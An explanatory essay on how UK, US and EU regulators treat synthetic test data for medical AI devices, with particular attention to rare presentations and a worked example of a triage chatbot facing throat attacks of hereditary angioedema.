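In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to AI with a medical purpose. Independent organisations called Approved Bodies assess the evidence for most devices above the lowest risk class. In the US, the main law is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the FDA reviews the evidence itself.

The FDA also publishes guidance on how it interprets the law. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) explains that "should" marks a recommendation and that manufacturers can use another approach if it satisfies the law. A draft carries less weight than a final version because the agency can still change it after public comment.

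Discussion papers and expert reports can help a manufacturer predict what a reviewer will ask, but they have no legal force and do not oblige the reviewer to accept a synthetic test.

### The UK working group's report

*Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device (AIaMDs)*, by Reich, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), sets out what a manufacturer should consider before giving synthetic data to a regulator. The MHRA convened the report's working group with the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank linked to the University of Cambridge. The group included MHRA staff, academics and people from industry, but the report is not official MHRA guidance.

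The report deals mainly with tables of structured data, such as ages, diagnosis codes and test results, that manufacturers use to develop and test AI before release. It therefore covers records from Synthea but excludes images and free text, including the FDA's simulated mammograms, the radiology reports that Philips generated in the AI Airlock, and simulated patients' conversations with a chatbot. Reich and colleagues expect some of their principles to be useful for later guidance on images and free text.

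They ask manufacturers to say how heavily they rely on synthetic data, using four levels. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Role of synthetic data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplements a large real dataset | 500 synthetic heart attacks added to 20,000 real ones |
| 2 | Fills gaps, together with expert knowledge or a model of the disease process | Specialists write rules for breathless patients missing from the real data |
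| 3 | Extends limited real data | A generator turns 30 real breathless patients into 1,000 synthetic ones |
| 4 | Provides most of the evidence, without additional real data or expert adjustments | A generated test set and no real patients |

The levels describe the manufacturer's evidence as a whole, so they can obscure weak evidence on one presentation. Suppose all 20,000 real patients in the first example had chest discomfort and none of the 500 synthetic patients did. The manufacturer could report level 1, although all its evidence on heart attacks without chest discomfort would be synthetic. Reporting a separate level for each presentation would avoid this.

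Reich and colleagues include testing edge cases among several acceptable reasons for using synthetic data. Edge cases are rare, unusual or extreme situations that real data may not represent well. They write that synthetic cases can help estimate performance in "low frequency but high-risk situations", but this overstates the value of synthetic cases if the manufacturer has no real cases to check the estimate against. They also suggest using synthetic data to calculate confidence intervals, which would have the same weakness.

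The report's advice on risk is hard to apply to rare emergencies. It describes synthetic data as especially useful where real data are limited, but recommends that manufacturers rely on it less as the risk of the device increases. These recommendations conflict for rare emergencies, where real cases are few and mistakes can cause serious harm. The report leaves regulators to weigh them case by case.

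The group says that in most cases, evidence for a regulator should not be purely synthetic unless there is a very strong justification. A manufacturer that relies only on synthetic data should explain the limitations and what they mean for the device's use. In the report's glossary, the group calls testing on unseen real data the gold standard for validation before release, but accepts that a synthetic test set may sometimes be appropriate. The report gives no example of a strong enough justification.

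Many of the report's questions for manufacturers would expose faults in a synthetic test. These include how the generator's method differs from the AI's, whether the synthetic data are independent of the training data, whether the manufacturer used outside information to include edge cases, and how the manufacturer distinguishes acceptable extrapolation from clinically implausible cases.

The questions about data quality are easier to answer without addressing rare cases. They cover comparisons of single variables and of the relationships between variables. A manufacturer could respond with an overall R² of 0.98 and a table of common pairs, even if most rare diagnoses were missing. Reich and colleagues ask what other checks the manufacturer used when no real data are available for comparison, but they do not say which checks would be enough.

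On privacy, they prefer restricting access to the data over measures such as suppressing small groups or adding noise, which is sensible for rare cases. They also encourage manufacturers to collect data on how a device performs in real use during the five years before it needs re-certification, and to add extra monitoring if synthetic data left important questions unanswered.

### Newer findings from the AI Airlock

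In the Airlock's second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, one test result did not carry over to real use. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes work on seven products, including TORTUS, which turns speech in consultations into clinical notes. TORTUS's maker tested two safety mechanisms in a controlled virtual environment and then on real use, without affecting patients' care. The mechanism that removes invented content worked in both settings. The mechanism that protects against users who try to manipulate the system kept notes within their proper scope in the virtual tests, but it had no significant effect in real use because real users were not trying to manipulate the system.

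(The report also says that possible out-of-scope content fell from about 39% of real notes to 20% when guardrails were active. The first mechanism may explain that fall, but the report does not separate the two.)

The Airlock's expert committee concluded that manufacturers may wrongly treat synthetic or adversarial tests as proof of real-world performance. They risk preparing for conditions that seldom occur while missing variation that does occur. The concern about missed variation applies fully to rare diseases. The concern about preparing for uncommon conditions needs more care, because a good test should include a throat attack of hereditary angioedema even though such attacks seldom occur. Testing a rare situation is a problem only if the manufacturer presents the result as typical performance or builds the situation unrealistically.

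The appendix to the Airlock report defines "real-world testing" as running a product in its intended setting, separately from clinical decisions, and allows retrospective or synthetic data. A manufacturer could therefore call a test "real-world" under this definition even if it included no real patients.

Monitoring after release may not resolve doubts about an AI's performance on rare diseases. Another product, Eye2Gene, detects inherited eye diseases, which affect few people and can take a long time to reach a clear outcome. Genetic tests are also inconclusive for many patients, so the manufacturer often cannot tell whether the AI was right. The MHRA found that this makes it difficult to decide how large a drop in performance should trigger action.

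Amendments made to UK law in 2024 require more active monitoring. But according to the MHRA, the rules still rely on changes in performance being detectable, and action usually follows an identifiable incident. A missed rare disease may never be recorded as an incident, because the patient goes home with a different diagnosis and nobody connects the later harm to the AI.

The maker of DeepX AI, a skin cancer tool, asked whether synthetic or foreign data could make up for a shortage of UK patients with certain skin tones. The MHRA reports the question but does not answer it. It recommends that manufacturers record which demographic groups and clinical settings their test data under-represent, and say how they will address the gaps through monitoring. The recommendation does not mention unusual presentations, though recording which of these are under-represented would be just as useful.

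A third phase of the Airlock began in April 2026 with three years of funding. Recommendations from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA launched in September 2025, will shape the phase's priorities. When the MHRA updated its report in July 2026, it still expected those recommendations later that year.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's 2025 draft makes one direct recommendation on synthetic data, which covers both training and test data. Manufacturers who use such data to support an application should explain fully how they generated it and why it suits the purpose.

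Several of the draft's general recommendations are also relevant to synthetic test sets:

- Test data should generally come from different clinical sites than those used to develop the AI, and at least three varied US sites may be appropriate.
- Developers should not have access to the test data while they build the AI.
- Manufacturers should process test data only in ways that reflect what the AI will meet in use.
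- They should describe the patients' diseases, including severity, subtype, other conditions and the spread of the disease spectrum.
- They should report results for subgroups, because good performance in some groups can hide poor performance in others.

A synthetic patient has no clinical site, so the first recommendation is difficult to apply. If the manufacturer trained both the AI and the generator on one hospital's records, testing on the generated patients would not be an independent check, as testing on a second hospital's patients would. Synthetic records can also be too tidy to meet the recommendation on processing. Truong and Röttger warned about this tidiness in Synthea, whose disease courses are idealised.

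The FDA also wants to know which version of the AI the manufacturer tested, to be sure nobody adjusted the AI to fit the test data. Kern's perfect score for TrialTriage would raise this concern because it came from rerunning the same cases after correcting the rules.

The draft was still not final in October 2026. The FDA had put it on the lower-priority "B-list" in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is now one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027. Manufacturers can already ask FDA staff about using synthetic test data before they apply, and the draft encourages this for new validation methods.

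FDA scientists are more openly positive about synthetic data. Some of them built the simulated mammograms in VICTRE and M-SYNTH. *Synthetic Data for Medical Imaging AI*, the abstract of an FDA talk, argues that synthetic data can supplement patient data when developers evaluate medical AI. This research finding does not commit the agency's reviewers to accept any particular test.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

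In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices such as chatbots that answer patients' questions. According to the FDA's web page, the paper is not guidance or draft guidance and does not describe the evidence the agency expects in future applications. The comment period closed on October 19.

The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the AI acts and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, gives some of the paper's examples. Advice on treating poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain is high risk, even though the AI only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor"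 does not make such advice less directive.

Manufacturers would then test the device in two stages. In the first, which the FDA calls benchmarking, they would run many standardised tests outside patient care. The law firm WSGR reports that synthetic data, simulations and virtual patients could help automate these tests, and that the FDA asks how manufacturers should account for differences between synthetic and real data. The agency has not yet proposed a solution to this central problem.

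One of the ten proposed areas of benchmarking is whether the device recognises an emergency and responds in time. According to Innolitics, testers would check how long the device takes to advise urgent care as a patient's condition develops, and whether it reassures people too readily. They would also count unnecessary referrals to emergency departments as errors. Synthetic cases suit this test because a tester can write an emergency that unfolds over several messages and pair it with a harmless case that starts the same way.

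The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks the device under more realistic conditions. The FDA suggests five approaches:

1. The manufacturer runs the AI on existing data from real patients, and may add synthetic data where real data are scarce.
2. The AI runs alongside normal care, but clinicians do not see its answers.
3. Trained actors play patients in conversations with the AI.
4. Clinicians judge its answers on real cases.
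5. The manufacturer carries out a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. Benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation is much sounder than benchmarking alone, but the second stage may not include any rare cases. A device could be tested on 500 synthetic emergencies and then on 300 ordinary patients, and nobody would have checked its emergency results against real emergencies. Using actors as patients would not solve this problem. They would test how the AI handles a conversation with a person, but a doctor has to write their scripts, so their symptoms would be as artificial as those in a written case.

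The FDA is also considering what to compare the AI with when there is no single correct answer. Innolitics quotes two of the options, a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". The second would set a low standard for rare diseases. Doctors often take years to recognise hereditary angioedema, so an AI could match the typical doctor and still miss most patients with the disease.

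Another proposal would let manufacturers release devices with more uncertainty about their benefits and risks if they monitored them more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release tests one version of the AI on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is a reasonable argument for common conditions, where errors soon accumulate. It is weaker for rare ones, because monitoring may find very few cases, and clinicians who review a random sample of conversations will probably see none. (Innolitics also has a business interest in how the FDA regulates these devices.)

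One question in the paper is whether outside organisations could hold test data that manufacturers never see. This could help with rare diseases, since one organisation could collect real cases from many clinics and use them to test every manufacturer's device. A single company would struggle to gather enough cases, and those cases would be less useful for the next test once its developers had studied them.

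Covington, another law firm, warned in August in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. But in October, Taylor reported that drafting guidance on generative AI was one of the FDA's top priorities for the next 12 months. In the meantime, the FDA's decisions on individual devices may show what evidence it will accept. Covington notes that in 2020 the agency approved the first plans for updating AI devices after release, years before it had formal guidance on such plans.

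### EU law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to evaluate devices using clinical data. It defines these as information on safety or performance from the use of a device, taken from sources such as clinical investigations, published clinical experience and monitoring after release. A test on synthetic patients does not fit this definition well, because it does not involve using the device on real patients. The manufacturer can still include the result with its other preclinical tests. The regulation also allows a manufacturer to argue that clinical data are not appropriate for a device, but this is hard to argue for an AI that diagnoses disease.

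The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI devices that need an independent assessment under medical device law. Their test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the device will be used, and developers must identify any gaps in the data that would prevent compliance.

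The Act's data rules mention synthetic data only in connection with bias. A developer may use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. This encourages developers to try synthetic data first for privacy reasons, but the rules do not address whether a synthetic test is good evidence of performance.

These requirements were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. Neither date has arrived, so manufacturers currently have to satisfy only the device regulation.

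### Representative data and rare presentations

The UK working group, the FDA's draft and the AI Act all call for data that represent the patients who will use the device. This protects against a test set made up only of easy cases, but even a large, perfectly representative test set may contain nobody with a particular rare disease. A manufacturer could therefore meet the requirement in full and have no evidence on that disease.

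It would be better to require test sets to represent the patients within each important presentation. Manufacturers could then include as many rare cases as they need and reweight the results to reflect real frequencies. The FDA's request for subgroup results is a step toward this, but its list of characteristics can be read as not requiring results by presentation. A manufacturer could report heart attacks by age, sex and severity without separating patients who had chest discomfort from those who did not.

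Reich and colleagues agree more with the FDA on how to document a test. Both want manufacturers to explain how they made synthetic data and to keep test data separate from training data. Both also consider accepting some uncertainty before release if monitoring can reduce it later.

Neither the UK working group nor the Airlock report gives a minimum number of real cases for a rare presentation. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should choose sample sizes for clinical confirmation, and the AI Act sets no number for "sufficiently representative". Regulators have good reason to avoid a single figure for all devices, since 59 real cases are easy to collect for some presentations and impossible for others. They could still ask manufacturers to report the number of real and synthetic cases for each presentation.

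### A triage tool with synthetic evidence on one emergency

Suppose a company makes a chatbot that tells members of the public how soon they need care. It has tested the chatbot on 5,000 real patients with common complaints. For throat attacks of hereditary angioedema, it has only 500 synthetic conversations, in which the chatbot missed five emergencies, a miss rate of 1% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 2.3%). The company wants to claim that the chatbot recognises these attacks.

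The chatbot has a medical purpose, so in the UK the company must comply with the 2002 regulations. The working group's report does not strictly cover conversations, but its principles suggest that regulators would be sceptical. The evidence looks like level 1 overall, and it is entirely synthetic for the throat attacks, where a mistake could be fatal. The company would need a very strong justification for having no real cases of these attacks.

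A company testing for throat attacks would have trouble arguing that real patients were unavailable, because a few specialist centres could probably find 59 people who have had one. A company testing for a blood cancer masked by a vitamin deficiency could make a much better case.

Under the draft US guidance, the FDA would ask how the company generated the conversations and why they are suitable. Under the discussion paper's approach, the chatbot would probably be high risk, because it tells patients what to do and they may be unable to check its advice. The company could use the synthetic conversations for part of the benchmarking. For the clinical confirmation, it could use synthetic cases to supplement scarce real ones, but it has no real cases of throat attacks. It would also have to show that the chatbot does not send everyone with a slightly swollen lip to an emergency department.

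In the EU, the synthetic result could support the company's preclinical testing, but it would not supply the clinical data that the device regulation normally requires.

The company might offer to monitor the chatbot closely after release. Suppose the chatbot has a million regular users, about 20 of whom have hereditary angioedema, and those 20 consult it about two throat attacks a year in total. Five years of monitoring would yield ten attacks, too few to support the claim even if the chatbot handled them all correctly, and collecting 59 would take about 30 years. The company would also need hospital records or patient reports to identify which conversations were about real attacks.

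The company would have less to prove if it added a fixed rule to the chatbot that sends anyone with throat swelling or difficulty breathing to emergency care, whatever the cause. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a device the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational system with a fixed protocol inside it. With such a rule, the chatbot would not need to recognise hereditary angioedema in a throat attack. The synthetic conversations could test whether the chatbot applies the rule when patients describe the swelling in different ways. They can support that claim much better than a claim that the chatbot recognises the disease.

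They still would not show whether real patients mention the swelling early enough. To find out, the company could ask people who have had a throat attack to describe the first hour of the attack to the chatbot in their own words, leaving out what they learned later where possible. Their memories would be imperfect, but the company would have real accounts to compare with its synthetic ones, and the test would put nobody in danger.
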